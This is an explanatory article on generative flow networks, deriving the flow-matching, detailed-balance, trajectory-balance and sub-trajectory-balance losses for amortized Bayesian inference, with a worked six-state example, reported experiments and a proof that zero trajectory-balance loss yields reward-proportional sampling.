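# GFlowNet balance losses as consistency constraints for amortized inference

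## Amortized inference and flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a neural network that builds an object step by step and samples each finished object with probability proportional to a given positive score. The objects can be molecules, causal graphs or competing hypotheses about a dataset. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, June 2021) introduced the method as a way to propose varied drug molecules, and later work turned it into a general tool for Bayesian inference. Training needs no examples of correct samples. It minimizes a loss that compares two ways of computing the same quantity and reaches zero only when they agree. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the paper, later drew on the same idea in Scientist AI, a proposal for a non-agentic AI that estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals.

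### Why exact Bayesian inference is intractable

Bayesian inference starts from a set of hypotheses, a prior probability P(h) for each one, and a likelihood P(D | h), which is the probability that hypothesis h gives to the observed data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis in light of the data:

P(h | D) = P(h) · P(D | h) / P(D), where P(D) = Σ P(h′) · P(D | h′) over all hypotheses h′

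The numerator is usually easy to compute for any single hypothesis, but the denominator is hard to compute because it has a term for every possible hypothesis. In a causal graph, for example, an arrow from one variable to another represents a direct causal influence, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. There are 25 such graphs with three variables and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ with ten. In *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis on this problem, Deleu (2025) says the posterior is typically intractable because the number of possible structures is vast.

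Keeping only the best-scoring hypothesis would take less computation, but it would discard the uncertainty that the posterior represents. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two correlated variables, A and B. Passive observation cannot in general distinguish "A causes B" from "B causes A", although the two graphs imply different outcomes for an experiment on A. A method that returns a single graph has to choose between them arbitrarily, and Deleu warns that decisions based on such a choice can be unsafe.

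### Markov chains and amortized inference

The established way to avoid computing the sum P(D) is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm keeps one hypothesis at a time, proposes a small change to it, and accepts or rejects the change by comparing the scores of the old and new hypotheses. The comparison uses only the ratio of their numerators in Bayes' rule, so P(D) cancels out. In the long run, the chain visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability.

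MCMC can take a very long time to converge. Good hypotheses often sit in small, separate regions, called modes, with poor hypotheses in between, and a chain that moves in small steps rarely gets across. Jain and colleagues note that in high dimensions the time to move from one mode to another can grow exponentially. MCMC also starts from scratch for each new dataset, as *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), a study of a statistical model of decision-making, points out.

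Amortized inference trains a network on many inference problems so that it can then answer a new one almost at once. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), which credits the concept to a 2014 paper by Gershman and Goodman, describes it as shifting the computational burden from the moment of use to a large training phase. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python package that trains such networks on simulated data.

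How much time this saves depends on how slow the MCMC was. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) studies pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. A typical MCMC fit of one pair takes about 45 hours on 80 processor cores, while the trained network needs about 0.45 milliseconds on one graphics processor. Training took about 300,000 simulations, roughly as many as MCMC uses for a single pair. *From Mice to Trains* (2026), a paper on graph data, found much less advantage. Training took 38 minutes, while MCMC took 33 minutes for all 500 test graphs. At that rate, the network starts to save time only somewhere beyond 570 graphs. The network was also somewhat less accurate. Its results were close to those of MCMC overall, but only MCMC was well calibrated for the log-likelihood.

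That loss of calibration is the general risk with amortization. Running a chain longer brings it closer to the posterior, but training fixes a network's accuracy, and running more queries does not improve it. The training loss therefore matters a great deal, as does whether a low loss means a correct answer.

GFlowNets are trained differently from the networks in these examples. The star-pair network learns from simulated pairs of parameters and data, whereas a GFlowNet needs only a score function that it can query any number of times, such as prior times likelihood. In an online tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) conclude that training quality depends on the computation available for queries rather than the size of a fixed dataset, so the main danger is underfitting. A basic GFlowNet serves one posterior. It amortizes sampling, since each further sample requires one short construction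 instead of a long chain. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021), the main theoretical treatment, also defines a conditional version that takes extra information as input, such as the dataset, so that one trained network can serve many posteriors.

### States, trajectories and flows

Jain and colleagues build up to GFlowNets from a single equation. Let π(x) be the probability with which the network samples object x. Let R(x) be the object's score, which the GFlowNet literature calls its reward, and let Z, the normalizing constant, be the sum of all rewards. Correct sampling then means

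π(x) · Z = R(x) for every object x.

Both π and Z are initially unknown, so the network estimates each, and the loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of Zπ(x) = R(x). No single equation contains the intractable sum, but together the equations determine it. Because the probabilities π(x) sum to 1, summing both sides over every x gives Z = Σₓ R(x), the total reward. In Bayesian inference, R(x) is the prior times the likelihood, Z is P(D), and π is the posterior.

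With 10¹⁸ objects a network cannot output a separate probability for each, so a GFlowNet divides the choice into small steps. The steps form a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to a point already passed. Each point is a state, meaning a partly built object. Construction begins at an empty initial state, s0, and stops at a terminal state, a finished object x with reward R(x) > 0. A trajectory is a complete path of states from s0 to a terminal state. Several trajectories can end at the same object, just as attaching the same fragments in a different order can produce the same molecule. (Some papers add one common final state after all the finished objects; Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, end each trajectory at the object itself, which is simpler.)

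Each arrow s → s′ has two probabilities. The forward policy P_F(s′ | s) is the probability that the next step from s leads to s′. The backward policy P_B(s | s′) is the probability that the previous state was s, given that construction has reached s′.

Flow ties the two policies together. Bengio and colleagues, in *GFlowNet Foundations*, picture a stream of particles that enters at s0 and runs along the arrows to the finished objects. The edge flow F(s→s′) is the amount that passes along one arrow, and the state flow F(s) is the amount that passes through one state. Both policies are then shares of flow:

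P_F(s′ | s) = F(s→s′) / F(s)

P_B(s | s′) = F(s→s′) / F(s′)

State flows are unnormalized probabilities. When the flow into each object equals its reward, the flow out of s0 is Z, and F(s)/Z is the probability that a construction passes through s.

### A worked example with four trajectories

An example graph has six states. The start leads to a or b. Construction can finish at x1 or x2 from a, and at x2 or x3 from b. The rewards are 1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 5 for x3, so Z = 8.

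Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are three rival hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/3, and the data have likelihoods of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.15 under them. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, which are the rewards divided by 100. This common factor changes Z but not the posterior, which is still 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8.

We can find flows that produce this posterior by working backward from the rewards. The only choice is how to divide the reward of x2 between its two parents. A uniform backward policy, which Hu and colleagues mention as a common choice, gives each parent half, so the arrows a→x2 and b→x2 carry 1 each. The arrow a→x1 carries the full reward of x1, which is 1, and b→x3 carries 5. So F(a) = 1 + 1 = 2 and F(b) = 1 + 5 = 6, and the flow through the start is 2 + 6 = 8, which is Z.

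Dividing each edge's flow by the total flow through the state it leaves gives the forward policy. From the start, the policy moves to a with probability 2/8 = 1/4 and to b with probability 6/8 = 3/4. From a, it moves to x1 or x2 with probability 1/2 each. From b, it moves to x2 with probability 1/6 and to x3 with probability 5/6.

| Trajectory | First step | Second step | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
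| start → a → x1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| start → a → x2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| start → b → x2 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| start → b → x3 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 5/8 |

Two trajectories end at x2, so its total is 1/8 + 1/8 = 2/8. The sampler therefore draws x1, x2 and x3 with probabilities 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, which are exactly the posterior probabilities.

Two routes lead to the hypothesis x2, and state flow counts its reward only once because F(a) = 2 includes only the share of that reward that travels through a. Valuing each state by the total reward within its reach would count x2 twice, giving 1 + 2 = 3 for a and 2 + 5 = 7 for b. A sampler that chose its steps in proportion to these values would go to a with probability 3/10 and to b with probability 7/10. It would end at x1, x2 and x3 with probabilities 1/10, 4/10 and 5/10, so x2 would get 40 per cent instead of the correct 25. Bengio and colleagues proved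 in the 2021 paper that, in general, this mistake multiplies the weight of each object by the number of trajectories that lead to it. For molecules, the number of building orders grows so fast with size that the sampler would produce large molecules at the expense of small ones.

The even split of x2's reward between a and b was a choice. If the backward policy sends a share q to a and the rest to b, then F(a) = 1 + 2q and F(b) = 7 − 2q. The forward policy changes to match, but the probabilities of the three hypotheses stay the same. Bengio and colleagues explain in *GFlowNet Foundations* that the rewards alone do not determine the flow, and that the backward policy determines which routes to a given object carry more of it.

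### Flow matching, the first consistency loss

The flows in the example came from a backward sweep over every state. Real problems have too many states for that, so a network has to estimate the flows from the small part of the graph visited during training. The 2021 paper turned the conservation of flow into a loss for training this network.

The practical aim was to generate a variety of good candidates. Drug-discovery laboratories test molecules in large batches, after scoring them with a model that is only a cheap approximation of the real assays. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes reward and tends to converge on one or a few top-scoring molecules, which is risky because the model may be wrong about them. Sampling in proportion to reward still favours high-scoring molecules but spreads the batch over many kinds.

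Conservation of flow means that whatever enters a state also leaves it. For every state s except the start,

Σ F(s′→s) over all parents s′ = R(s) + Σ F(s→s″) over all children s″.

Unfinished objects have R(s) = 0, and finished objects have no children, so for them the condition is simply that the inflow equals the reward. The flow-matching loss at a state is the squared logarithm of the ratio of inflow to outflow:

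L_FM(s) = (log inflow(s) − log outflow(s))²

Bengio and colleagues first wrote the loss with plain squared differences between flows, then switched to logarithms because the early states would otherwise dominate the loss. Flows near the start sum the rewards of a very large number of objects, so they can be exponentially larger than flows near the end. The logarithmic version also adds a small constant to both sides before taking logarithms, which reduces the weight of very small flows.

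If the condition holds at every state, a sampler that picks arrows in proportion to their flow visits each state s with probability F(s)/F(s0). The proof is by induction. At the start state s0, the probability is 1. Suppose the formula holds for all parents of s. Each parent s′ contributes its visit probability, F(s′)/F(s0), times the share of its flow that goes to s, F(s′→s)/F(s′). The F(s′) terms cancel, and the contributions of all parents add up to F(s)/F(s0). At a finished object x, this equals R(x)/F(s0). Since the probabilities of all finished objects sum to 1, F(s0) must be Z, so the sampler produces x with the correct probability, R(x)/Z.

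Suppose that, before that point, the network outputs a flow of 1 on all six arrows of the example. The sampler then chooses evenly at every step and draws x1, x2 and x3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At x3 the inflow is 1 and the reward is 5, so the loss is about 2.59. At a and at b the inflow is 1 and the outflow is 2, so the loss is about 0.48 at each. The loss is zero at x1 and x2 because their inflows of 1 and 2 equal their rewards, yet the sampler draws both of them twice as often as it should. A local condition that holds at an object is therefore no evidence about that object's probability unless the conditions elsewhere hold too.

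The repair also shows how reward information moves. Raising the flow on b→x3 to 5 satisfies the condition at x3, but b now receives 1 and sends out 6, so the loss there rises from 0.48 to about 3.21. Raising start→b to 6 fixes this, and raising start→a to 2 fixes the last mismatch, at a. The total outflow of the start thus rises from 2 to 8. Gradient descent adjusts all the flows together, but the correction still has to travel from the finished objects back to the start. *GFlowNet Foundations* compares this to temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement-learning method that also trains neighbouring estimates to agree.

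The 2021 experiments tested the method on two tasks. The first used a four-dimensional grid with 8 positions per side and 16 high-reward regions near the corners, which was small enough to calculate Z exactly. The GFlowNet came close to the target distribution, while an MCMC sampler needed exponentially more samples to reach a comparable error. The second task was assembling drug-like molecules from fragments, in a space of up to 10¹⁶ states. The GFlowNet found more than 1,500 distinct molecular scaffolds with a predicted score above 8, while MARS, an MCMC method for molecules, found fewer than 100.

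Only the grid result directly tests whether sampling was proportional to reward, since nobody can compute Z for the molecules. The grid also favors GFlowNets, because its high-reward regions form a regular pattern and a network that has found a few of them can extrapolate to the others. Bengio and colleagues concede in *GFlowNet Foundations* that if modes lie at random, there is no reason to expect a GFlowNet to do significantly better than MCMC. Evidence on Bayesian inference itself comes from *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu and colleagues, 2022), in which a GFlowNet trained to sample causal graphs accurately approximated the exact posterior on small graphs.

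"Flow matching" has since gained a second, unrelated meaning. In work such as *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2025), it refers to learning a velocity field that gradually transforms simple noise into data, without a graph of states or a reward.

A practical drawback of flow matching as a loss is that it has to add up the flows from all parents and to all children at each state, and in the molecule task a single state offered between 100 and 2,000 possible actions. Later losses avoid these sums by comparing the two sides of the balance condition elsewhere. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (2026) sorts the losses by where they make this comparison: flow matching at states, detailed balance on single arrows, trajectory balance along whole trajectories, and sub-trajectory balance along parts of trajectories.

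## Detailed, trajectory and sub-trajectory balance losses

A network that outputs a backward policy as well as a forward one can avoid flow matching's sums over parents and children. Each edge s → s′ then has two estimates of its flow, F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) from the state it leaves and F(s′) · P_B(s | s′) from the state it enters.

The detailed-, trajectory- and sub-trajectory-balance losses all compare these two estimates, the forward side and the backward side, in the same way. The balance residual is the logarithm of the ratio of the forward side to the backward side, so it is zero when the two agree. The balance loss is the squared residual, averaged over training paths drawn from a distribution called the training sampler. Training is on-policy if the training sampler is the current forward policy and off-policy otherwise.

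### Detailed balance on single edges

*GFlowNet Foundations* introduced detailed balance as a condition on every edge s → s′:

F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) = F(s′) · P_B(s | s′)

At a finished object x, the known reward R(x) takes the place of F(x). The loss on an edge is

L_DB(s→s′) = ( log [ F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) ] − log [ F(s′) · P_B(s | s′) ] )²

For any state, the network must output an estimate of the state flow, a distribution over next steps and a distribution over previous steps. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, ran the first experiments with this loss and used one network for all three outputs, with a separate final layer for each. One training step goes as follows:

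1. The training sampler, usually a slightly randomized version of the forward policy, builds one object from the start state.
2. The network computes F, P_F and P_B at each state on the path, and the reward function scores the finished object.
3. The program computes the residual of each edge on the path and adds up the squares.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this sum.

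Suppose the forward policy in the example graph is still uniform at every step, but the flow estimates are already correct, with F(b) = 6 and Z = 8. The sampler draws the path start → b → x3. Since b and x3 each have one parent, the backward probabilities are 1. On the first edge, the forward side is 8 × 1/2 = 4 and the backward side is 6, so the residual is log(4/6) = −0.405. On the second edge, the forward side is 6 × 1/2 = 3 and the reward is 5, so the residual is log(3/5) = −0.511. The squared residuals are 0.164 and 0.261.

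Both residuals are negative because the policy sends too little flow along these edges, so gradient descent makes both steps more likely. It also adjusts F(b). Under the current policy, the first edge would balance at F(b) = 4 and the second at F(b) = 10, so the first edge's loss pushes F(b) down and the second's pushes it up.

### Trajectory balance on complete paths

Trajectory balance follows from detailed balance by multiplication. Write down the detailed-balance condition for each edge of a complete path s0 → s1 → … → sn = x, then multiply all the left sides together and all the right sides together. The left product contains the flows F(s0) to F(sn−1), and the right product contains F(s1) to F(sn). Every flow between the two ends appears on both sides and cancels. Since F(s0) = Z and F(sn) = R(x), what remains is

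Z · Π P_F(s_t | s_t−1) = R(x) · Π P_B(s_t−1 | s_t), with both products over t = 1, …, n

Whitammer and colleagues turned this condition into a loss on a complete path τ:

L_TB(τ) = ( log [ Z · Π P_F(s_t | s_t−1) ] − log [ R(x) · Π P_B(s_t−1 | s_t) ] )²

Logarithms turn the products into sums, so a path's residual is the sum of its edges' residuals. For start → b → x3, the sum is −0.405 − 0.511 = −0.916. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the forward side is 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2, the backward side is 5, and log(2/5) = −0.916. The squared residual is 0.840. It does not depend on the estimate F(b), which cancels when the edge residuals are added.

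Edge residuals of opposite sign partly cancel when summed along a path. On the path start → b → x2, the first edge's residual is −0.405. The second edge has a forward flow of 3 and a backward flow of 2 × 1/2 = 1, so its residual is log 3 = 1.099, and the path's residual is −0.405 + 1.099 = 0.693. If the edge residuals cancel completely, the path has zero loss even though its edges are out of balance. Small edge residuals do guarantee a small path residual, because the square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares.

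For the trajectory balance loss, the network outputs the forward and backward policies and log Z, a single number that all paths share. In a training step, the sampler draws a complete path and the reward function scores its endpoint, x. The program adds the log-probabilities of the forward steps and, separately, those of the backward steps, then combines the two sums with log Z and log R(x) into one residual. A single gradient update then changes both policies and log Z.

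Whitammer and colleagues gave log Z a much higher learning rate than the policies (0.1 and 0.001 in one set of experiments). Because the loss is quadratic in log Z, each update moves log Z toward a running average of log [R(x) · Π P_B] − log Π P_F over the sampled paths. With the uniform policy of the example, this quantity is log 4 on three of the four paths and log 20 on the path to x3, so its average is log 5.98. The estimate of Z therefore starts below the true value of 8 and reaches it only as the policy improves.

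The backward policy can also be fixed during training, for instance to a uniform policy. Whitammer and colleagues did this for molecules because it is hard to build a network that gives the same output for every equivalent representation of a molecule. Learning both the forward and backward policies allows the network to learn any of the many correct flows, and on a 64 × 64 grid, models trained this way converged much faster.

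### Sub-trajectory balance and the weight λ

The same multiplication works on part of a path. For a segment that runs from s_i to s_j, the flows in the middle cancel and the two end flows remain:

F(s_i) · Π P_F(s_t | s_t−1) = F(s_j) · Π P_B(s_t−1 | s_t), with both products over t = i + 1, …, j

The loss L(i, j) is again the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides. Whitammer and colleagues described this generalization in an appendix, and Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability*, developed it into a training method called SubTB(λ). It uses all n(n + 1)/2 segments of a sampled path and gives each a weight that depends on its length:

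L_SubTB = Σ λ^(j−i) · L(i, j) / Σ λ^(j−i), with both sums over all 0 ≤ i < j ≤ n

When λ is close to 0, its higher powers are negligible next to λ itself, so one-edge segments share nearly all the weight equally and the loss approaches the average detailed-balance loss. When λ is very large, the highest power, λⁿ, outweighs the others. Only the complete path has n edges and therefore this weight, so the loss approaches the trajectory-balance loss.

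The path start → b → x3 has three segments: its two edges and the whole path. Their squared residuals are 0.164, 0.261 and 0.840. At λ = 1 they have equal weight, so the loss is their mean, 0.422.

| λ | Weight of the two edges | Weight of the whole path | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.213 |
| 0.9 | 69% | 31% | 0.407 |
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 0.422 |
| 1.9 | 51% | 49% | 0.518 |
| very large | 0% | 100% | 0.840 |

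The network must produce the same outputs as for detailed balance. A training step samples a path, evaluates the network once at each state, computes the edge residuals, sums them over every segment, and takes one gradient step on the weighted average of the squared sums. A path with 237 edges has 28,203 segments, but this adds little compute because most of the compute goes to running the network, which happens once per state.

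### Slow reward signals and noisy gradients

If all three losses can reach zero together, the choice between them depends on how they train the network. Detailed balance, like flow matching, passes information about rewards back one edge at a time. Suppose that the network in the example estimates F(b) as 4 instead of 6. The first edge of the path to x3 then balances exactly, since 8 × 1/2 = 4, and all of the error is on the second edge, where the forward side is 2 and the reward is 5. A detailed-balance update raises F(b) and the probability of stepping from b to x3, but it doesn't change Z or the probability of the first step. The first edge goes out of balance only after F(b) has risen, and a later visit then corrects the probability of the first step. On a path with 100 edges, the correction has to be passed back in this way 100 times.

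With trajectory balance, one update on the residual of −0.916 changes Z and the probabilities of both steps. Whitammer and colleagues proposed the loss for this reason. They also note that the difference between the losses is smaller in practice. States share the network's parameters, so a change made for a late state also affects early ones, and the sampler visits early states far more often than late ones.

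Trajectory balance gives noisy updates. In the earlier example with F(b) = 6, the probability of stepping from the start to b is 1/2 and should be 3/4. A sampled path through b to x3 has a residual of −0.916, so the update raises that probability, while a path through b to x2 has a residual of +0.693, so the update lowers it. The average update over many paths moves the probability in the right direction, but the direction of a single update depends on a step taken after the choice it corrects. The detailed-balance residual on the first edge, by contrast, is −0.405 wherever the path ends.

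This steadiness depends on the estimate of F(b). With F(b) = 3, the residual on the first edge would be log(4/3) = +0.288, and training on any path through b would lower that edge's probability. This kind of systematic error is called bias, and random scatter between samples is called variance. Detailed balance has low variance but is biased while the flow estimates are wrong. Trajectory balance avoids this bias but has high variance. Sub-trajectory balance combines the two approaches. Madan and colleagues compare its learned state flows to the critic in reinforcement learning, a network that replaces the random outcome of the remaining steps with an estimate of its average.

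They tested this account on an 8 × 8 grid, using a separate parameter for every flow and policy value so that states could not influence one another through a shared network. At various points in training, they compared the directions of gradients computed from batches of 64 paths with that of a gradient computed from 1,024 paths. The small-batch and large-batch gradients were most similar for detailed balance and least similar for trajectory balance, with sub-trajectory balance in between. They also compared small-batch gradients from different losses with the large-batch trajectory-balance gradient. In the middle of training, the sub-trajectory balance gradients were closer to it than the trajectory-balance gradients were. On this small grid, sub-trajectory balance therefore reduced the error from noise by more than the error its bias added.

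### Experiments of 2022 and 2023

Whitammer and colleagues compared trajectory balance with flow matching and detailed balance on four tasks. The first task used the four-dimensional grid from 2021 and a 64 × 64 grid with the same number of finished objects but longer paths. All three losses reached the same low error, but detailed balance and trajectory balance tended to reach it faster than flow matching. Trajectory balance was slightly faster than detailed balance on the four-dimensional grid.

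The second was the molecule task from 2021, with at most eight steps per molecule. For a perfect sampler, the correlation between a molecule's log reward and its log sampling probability would be 1. On molecules held out from training, the correlation was significantly higher with trajectory balance than with either older loss. Training was also up to five times faster than with flow matching, mainly because the network no longer had to evaluate all the parents of each state, which detailed balance also avoids.

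The third task tests the explanation about reward signals more directly. The sampler writes a string of 120 bits from left to right, and the reward depends on how close the string is to the nearest of 60 hidden target strings. The sampler adds k bits per step, with k between 1 and 10, so the same strings take from 120 steps to 12. Each partial string has only one parent, so flow matching and detailed balance coincide. Their results improved as k grew and the paths became shorter, consistent with the explanation, although having more choices per step also hurt them. Trajectory balance did best at every value of k and found the target strings faster.

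The fourth task was to generate antimicrobial peptides, which are short proteins of up to 60 amino acids. The reward came from a classifier trained on 6,438 known antimicrobial sequences and 9,522 others. Each method generated 2,048 sequences, and the score was the mean reward of the best 100. Madan and colleagues repeated this task a year later and added a harder one, generating proteins of 237 amino acids with high predicted fluorescence. The table gives mean scores over three runs.

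| Method | Peptides, 2022 | Peptides, 2023 | Fluorescent proteins, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-trajectory balance | – | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Flow matching / detailed balance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Actor-critic with entropy bonus | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| MCMC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The peptide scores need careful interpretation because tuning the learning rate alone raised the score of trajectory balance from 0.85 to 0.90 between the two papers, an increase nearly as large as the 0.06 gap between trajectory balance and sub-trajectory balance. Madan and colleagues searched for better learning rates for trajectory balance and their own method, but kept the earlier settings for the other methods, whose scores did not change. The gap on fluorescent proteins is much larger and fits the expectation that the choice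 of loss matters more on long paths.

The best-100 score is also a poor measure of whether a network samples in proportion to reward, since a sampler that overproduced high-reward sequences would score well. The grids are again the better test. Madan and colleagues found that sub-trajectory balance with λ = 0.9 converged faster than trajectory balance at every grid size they tried. They also lowered the reward between the peaks to 0.0001, which makes it harder for the sampler to move between peaks. Trajectory balance then failed to find all the peaks on any two-dimensional grid larger than 8 × 8, while sub-trajectory balance continued to perform well.

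The best λ was 0.9 on the grids, 1 for molecules, 0.99 for fluorescent proteins and 1.9 for bit strings and peptides. At λ = 1.9, the loss is fairly close to trajectory balance. On a 60-step path, it puts about 92 per cent of the weight on segments of 55 steps or more, so the gain on peptides came from a loss that mostly compares nearly complete paths.

### Alternatives to the square

All these losses square the residual, but any convex function with its minimum at zero would also reach that minimum only when the two sides agree. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Squared Error*, asked what the choice of function changes along the way. The answer builds on a result that Whitammer and colleagues proved for the square. Let P*(τ) be the correct probability of a path, R(x) · Π P_B / Z. If the backward policy is fixed and training is on-policy, the average gradient of the trajectory-balance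 loss is proportional to the gradient of the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P_F ‖ P*) = Σ P_F(τ) · log [ P_F(τ) / P*(τ) ]

The reverse divergence, KL(P_F ‖ P*), weights each path by how often the network already takes it. Missing a whole group of good hypotheses therefore adds little to the loss, and training tends to settle on a few modes. The forward divergence, KL(P* ‖ P_F), instead weights each path by its correct probability, so missing a mode incurs a large penalty.

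Hu and colleagues proved that other functions of the residual correspond to other divergences in the same way. Their theorem also covers losses on single edges and segments if the sampling weights match the forward flow. In *f-Trajectory Balance*, Fawkes and Hartford (2026) show a one-to-one correspondence between suitable losses and the f-divergences, a broad family of divergences.

The formulas in both papers give the loss for the forward divergence as e^u − u − 1, where u is the residual with its sign reversed. For small errors this is close to u²/2, but for large errors it penalizes positive u much more than negative u of the same size. In the example, the policy takes the path to x3 too rarely, so u = 0.916 and the loss is 0.584. It takes the path through b to x2 too often, so u = −0.693 and the loss is 0.193. The ratio of the losses is about 3, compared with 1.75 for the squared loss.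 If the policy took a path a thousand times too rarely, the loss would be about 992, while u²/2 would be about 24. However, the penalty applies only if the sampler draws the path, and an on-policy sampler would seldom draw such a path.

Hu and colleagues designed three new losses around two properties, zero-forcing and zero-avoiding. A zero-forcing loss discourages the sampler from placing probability where the target has none and favours high rewards, while a zero-avoiding loss discourages it from missing regions the target covers and favours diversity. On grids, bit strings and molecules, Hu and colleagues report faster convergence and more diverse samples than with the squared loss. Fawkes and Hartford also found more modes on the grid with the forward divergence than with standard trajectory balance. In their experiments on molecule design and language models, the mode-covering losses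 produced more varied outputs.

Language-model developers had already derived a similar squared loss in another way. Fawkes and Hartford point out that the developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a loss closely related to trajectory balance for reinforcement learning. The model's answer to a prompt corresponds to the trajectory, and the training program estimates log Z from the average reward of a batch of answers instead of learning it.

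### Reinforcement learning and policy evaluation

The balance losses are closely related to losses in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Whitammer and colleagues note that detailed balance is equivalent to soft Q-learning if every state has only one parent. Madan and colleagues note that, under the same condition, the sub-trajectory loss is equivalent to path consistency learning. If states can have several parents, the agent also needs a reward of log P_B for each step. Without it, an agent in the example that received log R(x) at the end would count x2 twice, because two paths lead there. The extra reward of log(1/2) on each step into x2 corrects this by halving the weight of both paths.

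Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, use this connection to split training into two tasks. An evaluator network learns how far the current policy is from the correct one, and the policy then improves by following the evaluator's estimates. Sub-trajectory balance, by contrast, trains the state flows and the policy together with a single loss.

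The evaluator's output V(s) should equal the logarithm of the correct flow through s minus the KL divergence between the policy's remaining steps and the correct ones. At b in the example, the uniform policy goes to x2 or x3 with probability 1/2 each, so V(b) is the average of log(1 ÷ 1/2) = 0.693 and log(5 ÷ 1/2) = 2.303, which is 1.498. This is 0.294 less than the logarithm of the correct flow, log 6 = 1.792. The difference is the KL divergence between the policy's even choice and the correct probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6. At a, where an even choice is correct, the difference is zero.

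Niu and colleagues train the evaluator with the squared sub-trajectory residual, replacing F(s) with e^V(s) and keeping the forward policy fixed during the update. While that policy is wrong, the residuals on individual segments cannot all be zero, so V settles at values where they average to zero.

On a 256 × 256 grid, this method ended closer to the target distribution than sub-trajectory balance, and it was faster and more stable than an earlier way of training the evaluator. On a 128 × 128 × 128 grid, all the methods reached similar accuracy, but the two that trained an evaluator got there sooner. Niu and colleagues also tested it on causal-graph problems. With ten variables, it found graphs with a higher average reward than sub-trajectory balance did, and it was also closer to the target distribution by one estimate. These results are evidence against treating sub-trajectory balance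 as the best available method, but the new method's inventors ran the comparisons themselves, with five runs per method.

### Detailed balance in pathfinding

Detailed balance was too slow to use in *Learning Shortest Paths with Generative Flow Networks* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2026), which trained GFlowNets to solve Rubik's Cubes. The start state is the solved cube, each step turns one face or layer, and every arrangement has a reward of 1. The forward policy thus learns to scramble the cube, and the backward policy learns to return a scrambled cube to the solved state. Turns can be undone, so the graph contains loops, and the loss includes a penalty on total flow that favours short paths.

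Training converged very slowly when Morozov and colleagues first tried detailed balance. They attribute this to the training signal, most of which comes from the solved cube, which every path contains but most single edges do not. They switched to trajectory balance and applied it to every initial stretch of a sampled path. Construction may stop at any arrangement, so each stretch counts as a complete trajectory. The network did not have to learn Z, because Z equals the number of arrangements when all rewards are 1.

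When solving a cube, the program keeps a limited number of the most probable partial solutions at each step. For the 4 × 4 × 4 cube, it had to keep 4,096 to solve all 43 test cases, while CayleyPy Cube, a leading learned solver, needed 262,144. When each kept about two million, both solved every case, and CayleyPy's solutions were slightly shorter, averaging 53.5 moves against 53.9. Morozov and colleagues give no figures for the runs with detailed balance. We can also learn little about balance from their success with the other loss, because the flow penalty means that the trained network need not satisfy the balance conditions exactly, and a solver needs only the right moves, not their exact probabilities.

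## What zero loss on every trajectory guarantees

Bayesian inference needs correct probabilities, and Whitammer and colleagues proved that trajectory balance gives the correct ones in the ideal case. If all rewards are positive and the residual is zero on every complete trajectory, the forward policy samples each finished object x with probability R(x) divided by the sum of all rewards, and the learned Z equals that sum.

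### The proof

Let P_F(τ) be the product of the forward probabilities along a path τ, and let P_B(τ | x) be the product of the backward probabilities along the same path, read from its endpoint x. A zero residual means that

Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x) for every path τ that ends at x.

1. Add these equations over all paths that end at x. The forward probabilities of these paths sum to π(x), the probability that the policy produces x, so the left side becomes Z · π(x).
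2. On the right, the backward probabilities sum to 1. A walk that starts at x and keeps stepping to a parent must end at s0, because the graph has no loops and s0 is the only state without parents. The paths in the sum are all the routes such a walk can take. The result is Z · π(x) = R(x).
3. As before, summing this equation over all finished objects gives Z = Σ R(x), so π(x) is the reward of x divided by the total reward.

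In the example, two paths lead to x2. For each path, the forward side of the balance equation is 8 × 1/8 = 1 and the backward side is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Adding the two equations gives 8 × 2/8 = 2, which is the reward of x2.

Training never computes these sums, but the proof can rely on them because the network's output layer turns its scores at each state into probabilities that sum to 1. This constraint also rules out a trivial solution in which each backward probability is set to whatever value balances its edge. With the uniform forward policy and F(b) = 6, the edge from the start to b has a forward flow of 4, so a backward probability of 4/6 would balance it. But b has only one parent, so that probability must be 1. Bengio and colleagues give the general rule that the backward policy can balance the edges into a state only if the forward flows into it add up to its state flow.

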